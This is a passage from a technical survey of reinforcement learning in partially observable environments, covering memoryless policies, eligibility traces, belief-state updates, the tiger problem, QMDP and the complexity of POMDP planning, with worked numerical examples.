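Whitehead and Ballard's consistency test is meant to rule out these failures. An internal state passes if the same action is best, with the same value, in every world state it represents. The state $x$ fails because the value of the best action differs between its world states. Their lion algorithm looks for inconsistent states by checking for overestimated values, then suppresses those values.

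The test is stricter than necessary. Suppose the sensors confuse $s_5$ and $s_6$ instead. Their values, 4000 and 5000, still differ, so the shared observation is inconsistent. One-step bootstrapping gives it a value of $2500/0.6 \approx 4167$, and $s_4$ and $s_3$ get about 3333 and 2667. These values are too high, but they still rise towards the goal, so the agent has no reason to turn back in any state. Merging states with different values does harm when it makes a step away from the goal look better than a step towards it.

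*Commit to the Bit* (Eberhard, Vernade and Muehlebach, 2026) studies a corridor in which all the cells look the same and the best move is always to go right. The agent gets a reward of −1 for entering each of the $k$ corridor cells, $k$ for reaching the far end, and −1 for giving up at the start. Going all the way therefore gives a total of 0, which is better than giving up. In 1,000 runs with different random seeds, ordinary Q-learning made no progress even in very short corridors.

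The costs show how exploration can cause this. Let $N$ be the average number of moves right that the agent makes inside the corridor for each time it gets out at the far end. One in $N$ of these moves pays $k$, and the rest cost 1 and lead back to the same observation. With no discounting, the shared value of going right, when that is the best-looking action, solves

$$V = \frac{k}{N} + \frac{N-1}{N}\,(V - 1), \qquad V = k - N + 1$$

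An agent that goes straight through has $N = k$ and learns $V = 1$, the true value of the first corridor cell. Every random step left requires another step right to undo it, and each extra step lowers $V$ by 1. At the start, entering is worth $V - 1$ and giving up is worth −1, so an agent that averages more than one extra step per crossing learns to give up.

Eberhard and colleagues change one line of the algorithm so that when the agent enters a new observation, it picks an action and repeats it until the observation changes. The agent may still try going left, but it no longer mixes lefts and rights within one crossing, so $N$ stays at $k$. This version quickly learned the best policy in their corridors. They prove that it finds the best memoryless policy whenever that policy would still be the best if the agent entered each group of look-alike states through a different one of its existing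 entrances. Earlier proofs required a stronger condition, that each action have the same optimal value in all states that share an observation. Whitehead and Ballard's chain meets neither condition, and committing to an action would not help there because the observation changes at every step.

### How far Monte Carlo learning helps

On the chain, the agent can bootstrap after two steps instead of one, without waiting for the end of the trip. The target for $s_2$ then comes from $s_4$, whose own target comes from $s_6$, so $x$ gets the Monte Carlo value of 3024. From $s_3$, going right is worth $0.64 \times 3024 \approx 1935$. Going left and then right returns the agent to $s_3$ after two steps and is worth $0.64 \times 1935 \approx 1239$. So the agent keeps going right, although its estimate for $s_3$ is still too low.

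Monte Carlo learning can still go wrong if the agent measures the values of states and picks the action that leads to the next state with the higher value. Measuring the return of each action avoids this. Suppose half of the trips start at $s_4$ instead of $s_0$. Two-thirds of the visits to $x$ are then in $s_5$, which raises the Monte Carlo value of $x$ to about 3349, above the 3200 of $s_4$. An agent at $s_3$ that compares the values of the neighbouring states will turn back, but one that compares the returns it received after going left (1638) and right (2560) will go right.

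*Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (Young and Sutton, 2020) shows that the first kind of agent can end up with the worst policy available. From a starting state A, the agent goes left through B and D or right through C and E. The left path gives rewards of 1 and then −1, a total of 0, and the right path gives −1 and then 3, a total of 2. The agent stores one value for both B and E, and another for both C and D. If it always goes left, it learns 0 for B and −1 for D. C shares D's value of −1, so going right looks worse. If it always goes right, it learns 2 for C and 3 for E. B shares E's value of 3, so going left looks better. The agent therefore always ends up going left. Its values are exact for every state on its current path, but it wrongly uses those values to judge the other path. With the rewards in a different order, the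 agent either oscillates between the two policies forever or settles on whichever one its starting point favours.

Pendrith and McGarity proved in *An Analysis of non-Markov Automata Games* that, when an agent learns from undiscounted Monte Carlo returns, the best memoryless policy is stable, meaning that once the agent has it, changing the action for any single observation never looks like an improvement. This guarantee does not hold for one-step bootstrapping or discounted returns. It fails with discounting because early visits to an observation count for more in the agent's total return than late ones, while the learner's average weights them equally.

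Stability also does not guarantee that the agent will find the best policy. In Pendrith and McGarity's example, the agent chooses between actions 0 and 1 twice in a row, and at the second choice it cannot see what it chose first. The rewards are 1 for choosing 0 both times, 2 for choosing 1 both times, −2 for 0 then 1, and 0 for 1 then 0. An agent that has settled on 0 both times would get less by changing either choice alone, so it keeps getting a reward of 1 when it could get 2.

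### How much of the loss comes from learning

An agent with a limited view can do badly because no policy based on its observations is good, or because it fails to find a good one. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (Gözel, 2026) separates these causes in a control problem that can be solved exactly. The agent tries to hold a quantity near zero by pushing on it, while a hidden, gradually changing force also pushes on it. The agent sees only the quantity and is penalized for both large deviations and hard pushes. Its best memoryless policy is to push back with 1.65 times the deviation, which gives a penalty 10.4 per cent higher than the best any controller could achieve from the same readings.

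In the actor-critic learner, a critic estimates values and an actor uses them to adjust the policy. With one-step bootstrapping, the actor's average update is zero only when the policy's correction is 24.8 times the deviation. That policy's cost is 35 per cent higher than that of the best memoryless policy. In all six runs that started at the best setting, the learner drifted away from it.

The cause is much like that of the false peak. The quantity stays away from zero longer than the agent's pushes would suggest because the hidden force keeps disturbing it. The critic cannot represent that force, so it attributes the persistence to the deviation itself and greatly overestimates the penalty for a large deviation. At the best setting, its estimated penalty rises 15 times too steeply, so the actor pushes far too hard.

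Gözel then varied λ, which runs from 0 for one-step bootstrapping to 1 for Monte Carlo returns. The learned policy's cost was still about a third higher than that of the best memoryless policy at λ = 0.95, but only 1.5 per cent higher at 0.99. The safe range of λ depends on the task, because the learner has to look ahead for roughly two to three times as long as the hidden force takes to change.

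Experiments with PPO, run for ten million steps with five random seeds per setting, showed the same pattern. The best memoryless policy has a cost of 0.220. With λ = 0.9, agents given only the current reading ended at a median cost of 0.318, and agents given the last 32 readings ended at 0.317. With λ = 0.99, the medians were 0.234 and 0.227. The 32 readings held enough information to estimate the hidden force, but the agents did not learn to use it. The extra readings did help at λ = 0.9 in an earlier implementation with shorter runs, so their failure to help here depends on the details of the code. The effect of λ appeared in both implementations.

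## How well can an agent do if it reacts only to what it sees now?

A memoryless, or reactive, policy picks each action from the current observation alone. It can always choose the same action for a given observation, or choose at random with probabilities set by the observation. Such a policy takes little computation to run, and an ordinary learning algorithm produces one whenever it treats observations as states. How much reward the agent loses by using one depends on the task.

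### Two states that look the same

Singh and colleagues use a world with only two states, a and b, to show how large the loss can be. Both states give the same observation. Action A takes the world to a, and action B takes it to b. The agent earns $R$ if its action changes the state and loses $R$ if the state stays the same. Let $R=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$. An agent that can see the state will change it at every step, for a return of $1/(1-0.9)=10$.

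An agent that cannot see the state has only two deterministic memoryless policies, always A and always B. At best, its first action changes the state and earns 1, and every later action loses 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, its return is $1-0.9\times 10=-8$. If it tosses a coin to choose each action, it earns 1 as often as it loses 1 on average, so its expected return is 0. If it alternates between A and B, at worst it loses 1 on the first step and earns 1 on every later step, for a return of $-1+0.9\times 10=8$.

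| Policy | Return from the better start | Return from the worse start |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the state | 10 | 10 |
| Always the same action | −8 | −10 |
| Coin toss | 0 | 0 |
| Strict alternation | 10 | 8 |

So random choice can beat every fixed policy, which never happens in an MDP, where some fixed policy is always among the best. An agent that picks A with probability $p$ earns a long-run average reward of $-(2p-1)^2$ per step. It loses 0.64 per step if it picks A nine times out of ten, and breaks even only if it picks A half the time.

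Alternating actions earns more reward than choosing them by coin flip, but the agent has to remember its last action or whether the step is odd or even. This one bit of memory recovers nearly all the lost reward. Singh and colleagues left such policies out of their search because they require memory. All the gaps in the table grow in proportion to $R$, so there is no limit to how much reward an agent can lose by confusing just two states.

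*Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2024) shows that longer cycles can help in the same way. In its example, the agent walks along an endless row of cells, many of which look alike. Each cell has one right action, which gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent on, and one wrong action, which gives a reward of −1 and sends it back to the start. With $\gamma=0.9$, the best fixed memoryless policy has a return of 4.02, against 10 for an agent that uses its whole history. A policy that also depends on the step's position in a repeating cycle reaches 7.48 with a three-step cycle and 9.61 with a nine-step cycle. A four-step cycle reaches only 6.18 because it cannot reproduce a three-step one. This example is unusually favorable to periodic policies because nothing in it is random, so an agent could succeed by following a fixed sequence of actions without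 observing anything.

Aliasing also makes it less clear which policy is best. In an MDP, one policy is best from every state. But if the same action earns 100 in one of two look-alike states and loses 100 in the other, any policy change that raises the value of one state lowers the value of the other. Singh and colleagues therefore recommend judging a policy by its average reward per step, a measure that most of the experiments below use in some form.

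### Why the best rule is hard to find

With $|A|$ actions and $|\Omega|$ observations, there are $|A|^{|\Omega|}$ deterministic memoryless policies. A small maze with 4 actions and 30 observations has about $10^{18}$. In an MDP, the agent can avoid trying them all by improving its action in each state separately. Under aliasing, changing the action for one observation changes the mix of hidden states behind each of the other observations, so the best actions for those observations may change too.

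Littman proved in 1994 that deciding whether any fixed memoryless policy reaches a given target is NP-complete. Finding the best such policy is therefore NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it quickly in every case unless P equals NP.

Allowing random policies does not make the problem easier. *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* (Vlassis, Littman and Barber, 2012) shows that finding the best random policy is NP-hard even for an agent that sees nothing at all, although the agent could just try each action if it always had to use the same one. The proof starts from a network of nodes and gives the agent one action for moving to each node. The agent is penalized whenever it stays where it is or moves to a linked node. It does best by choosing evenly among the nodes in the largest set that has no links within it, and its overall penalty is then 1 divided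 by the size of that set, apart from a constant. A fast method for finding the best random policy would therefore also find the size of that set, which is a known NP-hard problem. The coin toss has the same structure, with two unlinked nodes and a penalty for staying put.

### Learning with eligibility traces

Hardness results describe the worst case. Loch and Singh, in *Using Eligibility Traces to Find the Best Memoryless Policy*, asked how a standard algorithm would do on test problems that other researchers had already used. They chose Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning that bootstraps from the action the agent really takes next instead of the one that looks best. After each step it computes an error:

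$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma\,Q(o_{t+1},a_{t+1}) - Q(o_t,a_t)$$

One-step Sarsa uses this error to correct only the entry for the latest observation and action. An eligibility trace $e$ spreads the correction over earlier ones. The agent sets the trace of the current pair to 1 and multiplies every other trace by $\gamma\lambda$, where $\lambda$ runs from one-step bootstrapping at 0 towards Monte Carlo learning at 1, as in Gözel's experiments. It then corrects every entry in proportion to its trace:

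$$Q(o,a) \leftarrow Q(o,a) + \eta\,\delta_t\,e_t(o,a)$$

On Whitehead and Ballard's chain, with $\gamma=0.8$ and $\lambda=0.9$, traces shrink by a factor of 0.72 per step. The move right from $s_3$ comes three steps before the last one, so its trace is still about 0.37 when the agent reaches the goal. Some of the correction therefore reaches $s_3$ without passing through the entry that $s_2$ and $s_5$ share.

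Crook and Hayes (2003), in *Learning in a State of Confusion*, tested this on the same chain with 100 runs per algorithm. With $\lambda=0.9$, both Sarsa and a version of Q-learning with traces found the best policy in every run. The one-step versions found it in just over 65 per cent of runs, more than one would expect given the false peak. They did this well because exploration faded to zero during each run, and an agent that has stopped trying left is unlikely to discover that left looks better. When Crook and Hayes kept 1 per cent of Q-learning's moves random, the number of runs with the best policy fluctuated throughout the experiment.

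### A grid, an office and a maze

Loch and Singh's first task was a 9 by 6 grid with walls and a goal in the top right corner. The agent sees only which of its eight neighbouring squares are blocked, so the 46 starting squares give only 30 different observations. Summed over all 46 starts, the learned policy took 416 steps to reach the goal, against 404 for an agent that knows its position. Littman had already found by exhaustive methods that no fixed memoryless policy does better than 416.

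Crook and Hayes trace much of the small loss to three squares with a wall along their right side. One is directly below the goal, where the agent should go up. Another is to the left of the goal, behind a wall, where it should go down and around. The best policy goes up in both, so from the square behind the wall the agent climbs to the top row and comes back down the next column, taking 11 steps instead of 7.

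In Crook and Hayes's 100 runs on this grid, Sarsa with $\lambda=0.9$ found the 416-step policy 80 times, and the other 20 policies failed to reach the goal from at least one square. One-step Sarsa and Q-learning never found the 416-step policy. One-step Sarsa learned 64 policies that reached the goal from every square, with an average of 457 steps, and Q-learning learned 81, with an average of 487.

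The second task was an office with 22 locations and four headings, which makes 89 states with the goal. The agent senses walls on its four sides and gets the correct reading only 70 per cent of the time. Loch and Singh's memoryless policy reached the goal within 251 steps in 77 per cent of trials. Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling's best earlier policy that kept a probability for every state succeeded in 44.6 per cent of trials. Their hybrid method succeeded in 58.6 per cent, though its median time to the goal was shorter, at 51 steps against 73 for the memoryless policy. An agent that uses its whole history perfectly can never do worse than a memoryless one, so these figures reflect how rough the planning methods of 1995 were and do not show that memory was useless in the office.

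In the third task, a maze of 4 by 3 squares, an agent that reacts only to what it sees now loses a lot of reward. It senses only whether there is a wall immediately to its left or right, and it slips sideways on a fifth of its moves. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for entering a penalty square next to it, and −0.04 for every other move. Loch and Singh checked all 4,096 fixed memoryless policies and confirmed that Sarsa had found the best, which earned 0.024 per step. A more elaborate method that tracked the probability of being in each state earned 0.12.

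The two left-hand corners and the square just left of the penalty cause much of the trouble because the agent sees a wall only on the left in all three. Beside the penalty it has to go up, since going right brings a penalty of 1. In the top left corner it ought to go right, but the same rule makes it go up, into the wall. It keeps hitting the wall until it happens to slip to the right, which takes ten tries on average and reduces its total reward by 0.4.

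Remembering one past observation raised the reward to 0.1124 per step. The square between the two left-hand corners has walls on both sides and doesn't touch the square beside the penalty. An agent that has just gone up from there and now sees a wall only on its left must be in the top corner, so it can safely go right. Remembering a second observation added nothing here, but it did help on Chrisman's shuttle task, where the agent carries supplies between two space stations. The average reward there rose from 1.02 with no memory to 1.37 with one past observation and 1.80 with two. The result with two matched the best methods based on state probabilities.

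In *The Effect of Eligibility Traces on Finding Optimal Memoryless Policies*, Loch tested how long the trace has to be by cutting it off after a set number of steps. With no trace beyond the current step, the agent on the grid reached the goal only from squares within 7 steps of it, and the agent in the office succeeded in 51 per cent of trials. A trace that covered one earlier step restored both results, to 416 steps and 77 per cent. Loch tried to invent a task that needed a longer trace and did not find one, but Gözel's control problem, where $\lambda$ had to be about 0.99, is such a task.

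### Learning to choose at random

Sarsa's final policy is deterministic, so it could not have learned to toss the coin in the two-state example. Jaakkola, Singh and Jordan, in *Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems*, designed an algorithm that can learn such a policy. It follows a random policy, uses Monte Carlo returns to estimate which actions do better than the policy's average for each observation, and makes those actions slightly more likely. Changing the policy also changes how often each hidden state occurs, but if the change is small enough, this effect is negligible compared with the gain and the average reward rises. The process ends at a local maximum, where no small change helps, although a very different policy might be better.

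Williams and Singh, in *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*, tested a variation of this algorithm. On the two-state problem, it moved from nine-to-one odds to an even split. In the 4 by 3 maze, it earned a reward of 0.047 per step, twice as much as the best fixed rule but less than half of what an agent earns by remembering one observation. Choosing randomly gets the agent out of the corner sooner, but also makes it occasionally step into the penalty.

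Their most practical example was a queue. Jobs of three types arrive, and the agent sends each job to one of three servers, which are each fastest at a different type. It sees the type of the new job but not how busy the servers are. The best fixed rule sends each job to its fastest server and places 87 per cent of jobs. The rest are lost because the chosen server is full. Half of all jobs are of the first type, so their server fills up first. The learned policy spread the load by randomly sending about a quarter of those jobs to the server whose own type is rarest, and it placed 95 per cent of all jobs.

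Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay (2015), in *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control*, proved that every POMDP has an optimal memoryless policy with only limited randomness. They used this result to search a smaller set of policies, and in their experiments the agents learned faster and performed better.

An agent that knows which step it is on may not need randomness. *Future memories are not needed for large classes of POMDPs* (Cohen and Parmentier, 2022) uses the fact that, in tasks with a set number of steps, some deterministic memoryless policy does as well as any random one if its rule can differ from step to step. With the rules for all other steps held constant, the expected total reward is a weighted average over the actions available at one step, so putting all the weight on the best action loses nothing. This argument fails when the agent must use the same probabilities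 at every step, as in the two-state example, where changing $p$ changes every step at once.

A clock also makes the search easier to organize. Van Zuijlen and Antunes (2025), in *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs*, improve the rule for one time step while holding the others fixed, then move to the neighbouring step, sweeping forwards and backwards through the task. Each change can only raise the return, and the process stops when no single-step change helps. Both this method and a standard one that gradually adjusts all the action probabilities were given a full model of a problem with 200 states, 50 observations and 20 steps. They reached the same result, in 0.7 seconds and 516 seconds respectively. The test problems were randomly generated, so the speed is weak evidence about mazes, where long runs of look-alike places may create many poor local optima. Van Zuijlen and Antunes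 also built versions that learn from data, but the better one needs access to the true state during training, which is realistic mainly in simulation.

### When reacting is enough

Cohen and Parmentier computed the best memoryless policies with a clock for a public collection of small POMDPs, each played for 20 steps. On 60 per cent of the problems, these policies scored within 20 per cent of an upper bound on what any agent with full memory could achieve, so the gap to the best such agent may be smaller. The clock probably helped. On Chrisman's shuttle problem, the gap was at most 8 per cent, whereas Loch and Singh's policy without a clock earned little more than half as much per step as the agents with memory. The two tests score the agent differently, so the figures are not exactly comparable.

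Reacting only to the current observation works well when states that look the same require the same action, or when the wrong action leads only to a short detour, as on the 9 by 6 grid. An agent's designer can often create one of these conditions. Loch suggests learning the best memoryless policy first and, if it performs poorly, adding a sensor, a finer distinction in an existing sensor or a past observation, then learning again.

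The method fails when the agent can't see the information it needs at the time it has to choose. In the corridor with a sign at its start, a memoryless agent at the junction can do no better than guess. The method also fails when the agent has to combine weak evidence over time. In the standard version of the two-door tiger problem, the agent doesn't know which door hides the tiger, but it can listen for an unreliable hint before it opens one. An agent with memory can keep listening until the hints clearly favour one side, whereas a memoryless agent treats each hint as the first, so listening again never makes it any surer. On this problem, Cohen and Parmentier's best memoryless policy lost reward overall, while their upper bound for an agent with memory was well above zero.

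## What would an ideal agent keep track of?

An ideal agent can keep track of the belief state, which is the probability of each possible state given the agent's history. With unlimited memory, it could store the whole history instead, but the history grows with every step and soon becomes too long to plan with. The belief state always has one number per state, and the agent can update it after each step without looking back at the history.

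### Updating a belief

Write $b(s)$ for the probability that the agent currently assigns to state $s$. When the agent takes action $a$, it first predicts where the action has led:

$$\bar b(s') = \sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s)$$

It then receives observation $o$ and applies Bayes' rule. The new probability of a state is proportional to its predicted probability times the chance that this state would produce the observation:

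$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\bar b(s')}{\sum_{x} O(x,a,o)\,\bar b(x)}$$

The denominator is the overall probability of the observation, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The agent has to know $T$ and $O$ to compute the update, so an exact belief requires a correct model of the world.

Suppose an agent is in a corridor of five cells with doors at cells 1, 3 and 4. Its sensor reports "door" or "no door" and is correct 90 per cent of the time. At first the agent has no information about its position. The sensor reports "door", the agent moves one cell to the right (or stays put if it is already at the end wall), and the sensor reports "door" again.

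| Belief in cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| After sensing a door | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| After moving right | 0 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| After sensing a door again | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.09 |

The last row comes from multiplying the probabilities of the two readings along each possible route. An agent now in cell 4 came from cell 3, so both readings were right, which has probability $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. For cell 2, the first reading was right and the second wrong, which gives 0.09. For cell 3, the first was wrong and the second right, which also gives 0.09. An agent now in cell 5 came from cell 4 or was already in cell 5, which gives $(0.9 + 0.1) \times 0.1 = 0.10$. These four values sum to 1.09, so the belief in cell 4 is $0.81/1.09$, or about 0.74.

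Sensing again without moving would not have told the three door cells apart. Moving helps because cells 3 and 4 are the only doors next to each other. If the agent moves right once more and senses no door, its belief that it is in cell 5 rises to 0.98. It could also have become certain of its position without a sensor, since moving right four times takes it to cell 5 from any starting cell.

Movement can also make a belief less certain. Spaan describes a robot in a circular corridor of 26 cells with three identical doors, where each move carries it three, four or five cells. After two door readings in a row, the robot has a good idea of its position. After a third move and a reading of plain corridor, it is less certain again, because the length of the move was uncertain and most cells are plain corridor.

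An ideal agent also updates its beliefs when it fails to see something. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, describe a row of four cells with a goal in the third. The agent senses only whether it is at the goal, and one move in ten goes the wrong way. At the start, it considers itself equally likely to be in any of the three non-goal cells. After two moves east without seeing the goal, it assigns a probability of 0.736 to being in the fourth cell, because it would probably have reached the goal if it had started in the first or second.

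### Why the belief can replace the history

Suppose two different histories lead to the same belief $b$. The expected reward for an action is $\sum_s b(s)R(s,a)$, so it is the same after either history. The probability of each next observation also depends only on $b$ and the action, and the next belief depends only on these and the observation received. The same argument applies at every later step, so any plan has the same expected reward after both histories. An agent therefore cannot earn more reward by remembering which history occurred.

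The belief therefore has the Markov property that a single observation lacks, and the POMDP becomes an MDP whose states are beliefs. The reward for an action in this belief MDP is the expected reward above, and each possible observation leads to one next belief. Its optimal value satisfies

$$V^*(b) = \max_a\Big[\sum_s b(s)R(s,a) + \gamma\sum_o \Pr(o \mid b,a)\,V^*(b_a^o)\Big]$$

where $b_a^o$ is the updated belief after action $a$ and observation $o$. A policy that is optimal for the belief MDP is optimal for the original problem.

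Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman explain in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* that such an agent cannot earn reward by choosing to believe that it is in a good state, because the update rule determines its belief. If its model is wrong, however, the agent can be confident in a false belief, and its expected rewards will also be wrong.

In Singh and colleagues' two-state world, alternating between the two actions does nearly as well as seeing the state. Each action leads to a known state, so the agent's belief is certain after one step, and alternating is its optimal policy. In the corridor with a sign, the belief distinguishes the left-turn case from the right-turn case all the way to the junction.

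An ideal agent would need to keep track of more than the most likely state. Kaelbling and colleagues imagine a robot that is almost sure it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor. It should perhaps look for a sign before doing anything else, but it can work this out only if it keeps track of how unsure it is.

A full belief can also contain far more than the agent needs. Cassandra and colleagues describe a 4 by 4 grid in which every cell looks the same except the goal in the bottom right corner. The optimal policy alternates between moving down and moving right until the agent reaches the goal. The agent's belief is different each time it moves down, but it only has to remember which move comes next.

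### When is it worth paying for information?

The tiger problem shows how an agent should act on its belief. In Kaelbling and colleagues' version, the tiger is equally likely to be behind either of two doors. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100, and opening the other gives +10. Listening gives a reward of −1 and indicates the correct side 85 per cent of the time. After the agent opens a door, the tiger is placed at random again and the game continues.

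Let $p$ be the agent's belief that the tiger is on the left. If the agent has only one action left, its expected rewards are

$$\text{open right: } 110p-100, \qquad \text{open left: } 10-110p, \qquad \text{listen: } -1$$

Opening the right door is best when $p$ is above 0.9, and opening the left door is best when $p$ is below 0.1. In between, the agent should listen, even though it will have no chance to use what it hears. Opening a door at even odds would give an average reward of −45.

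Information has value only if some possible result would change what the agent does, so with two actions left, the value of listening first depends on $p$. At $p=0.5$ it has no value, because one reading moves the belief to 0.85 or 0.15, and neither is extreme enough to justify opening a door. At $p=0.7$, the agent hears the tiger on the left with probability 0.64, which raises its belief to 0.93 and makes opening the right door worth about 2.27. Otherwise it listens again, for a reward of −1. The average is $0.64 \times 2.27 - 0.36 \approx 1.09$, compared with −1 without the information, so the reading is worth about 2.09, which exceeds the penalty of 1 for listening. Above $p=0.98$ the reading again has no value, since the agent would open the right door even if it heard the tiger on the right.

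When the game goes on indefinitely, the best plan is to keep listening until the agent has heard the tiger twice more on one side than on the other. The numbers show why a lead of two is right. Each extra reading on one side multiplies the odds by $0.85/0.15$, or about 5.7, and from this one can work out the results of stopping at different leads:

| Lead before opening | Chance of the right door | Average number of listens | Average total per door | Average per step |
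|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | −45 | −45 |
| 1 | 85% | 1 | −7.5 | −3.75 |
| 2 | 97.0% | 2.7 | 4.0 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 99.5% | 4.2 | 5.2 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 99.9% | 5.7 | 4.2 | 0.63 |

If the game ended after one door, the agent should wait for a lead of three. In the repeated game, a lead of two earns more per step because extra listening delays the next reward. Kaelbling and colleagues found that the best lead rises to five if listening is right only 65 per cent of the time. In both cases the agent can follow the plan by keeping a running count, without calculating probabilities.

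### Why the value function is piecewise linear and convex

With one action left, the value of a belief in the tiger problem is the highest of three straight lines. The same holds for any POMDP with a limited number of steps. Kaelbling and colleagues explain this with policy trees. A policy tree is a complete plan that fixes the first action, then the next action for each observation that might follow, and so on to the end. Carrying out a given tree $q$ from state $s$ has some expected return $V_q(s)$. If the agent is unsure of the state, the expected return is the average

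$$V_q(b) = \sum_s b(s)\,V_q(s)$$

which is linear in the belief. The agent chooses the best tree for its belief, so the optimal value is the upper edge of a finite set of straight lines, or of flat planes if there are more than two states. That makes it piecewise linear and convex, meaning that it curves upwards like a bowl.

The tiger problem has 27 policy trees for two actions, but only five of them are best for any belief. For $p$ above one half, these are the relevant ones:

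$$-2, \qquad 24.2\,p-16.85, \qquad 110\,p-101$$

In the first tree, the agent listens twice. In the second, it listens, then opens the right door if it hears the tiger on the left and listens again otherwise. In the third, it listens and then opens the right door whatever it hears. The lines cross at $p = 0.61$ and $p = 0.98$, and the remaining two trees are mirror images for $p$ below one half. Opening a door immediately never beats listening first, because the tiger then moves and the agent must take its last action with no information about where it is.

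The value function is convex, or bowl-shaped, so free information cannot lower the agent's expected value. Suppose a reading will move the agent from belief $b$ to either $b_1$ or $b_2$. The average of $b_1$ and $b_2$, weighted by their probabilities, is $b$. By convexity, the same weighted average of their values is at least the value at $b$, because an agent can always ignore what it has learned. The value function reaches its maximum where the agent knows the state, and the agent should give up reward for information when the expected rise in value is greater than the reward it gives up.

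With no limit on the number of steps, the value function is still convex but may consist of infinitely many pieces. If later rewards are discounted, planning over a large enough finite number of steps approximates this function as closely as desired.

### Why the QMDP shortcut never pays for information

Solving the belief MDP is expensive, whereas the MDP that would result if the agent could see the state is much easier. Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling's QMDP method, from 1995, solves this easier problem and averages the results over the belief:

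$$\pi_{\text{QMDP}}(b) = \arg\max_a \sum_s b(s)\,Q_{\text{MDP}}(s,a)$$

The agent still tracks its belief correctly, but $Q_{\text{MDP}}$ is the return of an agent that will see the state from the next step on, so the method assumes all uncertainty will vanish after one action. Chrisman's 1992 system used a similar rule.

The flaw is visible in the formula for $Q_{\text{MDP}}(s,a)$, which contains the reward, the transition function and the value of the next state, but not the observation function $O$. If two actions have the same reward and the same effect on the world, QMDP rates them equally, even if one would reveal the agent's exact location and the other would reveal nothing. If the informative action has a slightly lower reward, QMDP always prefers the other.

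The tiger problem does not expose this flaw. QMDP listens whenever $p$ is between 0.1 and 0.9, so it opens a door at a lead of two, as the best plan does. It listens because that is the only way to avoid opening a door, and it gets the information as a side effect. If the agent has a fourth action, waiting, which gives a reward of 0 and no information, then at $p=0.5$ QMDP chooses it over listening, which gives −1. Its belief does not change, so it waits forever and earns nothing, while an agent that listens until it has a lead of two earns about 1.08 per step.

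QMDP can still work well when the agent gets useful observations while doing the task, as when a robot passes landmarks on its way to a goal. It is a poor choice when the agent has to take extra actions to gather information.

### How hard is exact planning?

Planning means finding a good policy when the model is already known. For MDPs, algorithms can do this in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete when states are only partially observed. This makes it as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time, a class that includes all of NP and that most researchers believe is larger. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that, even with unlimited computation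 in advance, there is probably no way to carry out an optimal policy using a polynomial amount of time and memory at each step.

*Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) reviews later proofs that planning remains PSPACE-hard even if the policy may be worse than optimal by a small constant amount.

For tasks without a time limit, Madani, Hanks and Condon proved, in work first published in 1999, that some of these questions are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer them in every case. One such question is whether any policy has a discounted return above a given threshold. An agent can still approximate the best discounted return, because distant rewards hardly count. With $\gamma=0.9$, everything after the first 50 steps contributes about half a per cent of the total weight. But if the agent is judged by its average reward per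 step over an unlimited time, no algorithm can even approximate the best value in general, a result that Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie (2026), in *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs*, attribute to Madani and colleagues.

### Approximations that work in practice

An exact planner builds its plans backwards from the last step. If it has kept $|V|$ useful plans for the remaining steps, there are up to $|A||V|^{|\Omega|}$ candidate plans one step longer. The tiger problem has two observations, so five useful plans give 75 candidates. With ten observations, there would be nearly 30 million.

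Point-based planning limits this growth by planning for a limited set of beliefs instead of all of them. As Spaan explains, the planner simulates the agent to collect beliefs that the agent might really have, then keeps at most one best plan for each. Each plan's value is a line or plane over all beliefs, so it also gives a value for nearby beliefs. PERSEUS, which Spaan helped to develop, reduces computation further by updating randomly chosen beliefs only until no belief in the set has a lower value than before. HSVI and SARSOP choose beliefs more selectively, with SARSOP concentrating on those that an optimal policy would reach. All these methods depend on which beliefs are in the set. If the simulated agent never reads a sign, the planner may not discover what an agent could do after reading it.

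The belief can also be too large to store. Twenty doors that may each be locked or unlocked have over a million combinations, and the exact update has to consider all of them. A particle filter represents the belief by a sample of, say, a thousand possible states, called particles. At each step, it moves every particle according to the model, weights each one by the probability that it would produce the actual observation, and draws a new thousand in proportion to the weights. In the five-cell corridor, about 740 of the thousand would be in cell 4 after the second door reading. When places look alike, a small sample can lose one of them by chance. If the agent is actually in that place, later observations cannot bring it back into the sample unless the model happens to move another particle there.

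Both methods need a model of the world, or at least a simulator. An agent that has neither can train a neural network to compress its history into an approximate belief.

### When observations reveal enough

The hardness proofs rely on worlds that tell the agent almost nothing. Golowich and colleagues note that one of Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis's constructions gives no observations about the hidden state at all. They asked what would happen if every observation were at least somewhat informative. Let $Ob$ be the probabilities of the different observations under belief $b$. A POMDP is observable, in their sense, if there is a constant $c>0$ such that for any two beliefs

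$$\lVert Ob - Ob' \rVert_1 \ge c\,\lVert b-b' \rVert_1$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute differences. Beliefs that differ a lot must therefore predict noticeably different observations. A sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise meets the condition with $c=\tfrac12$.

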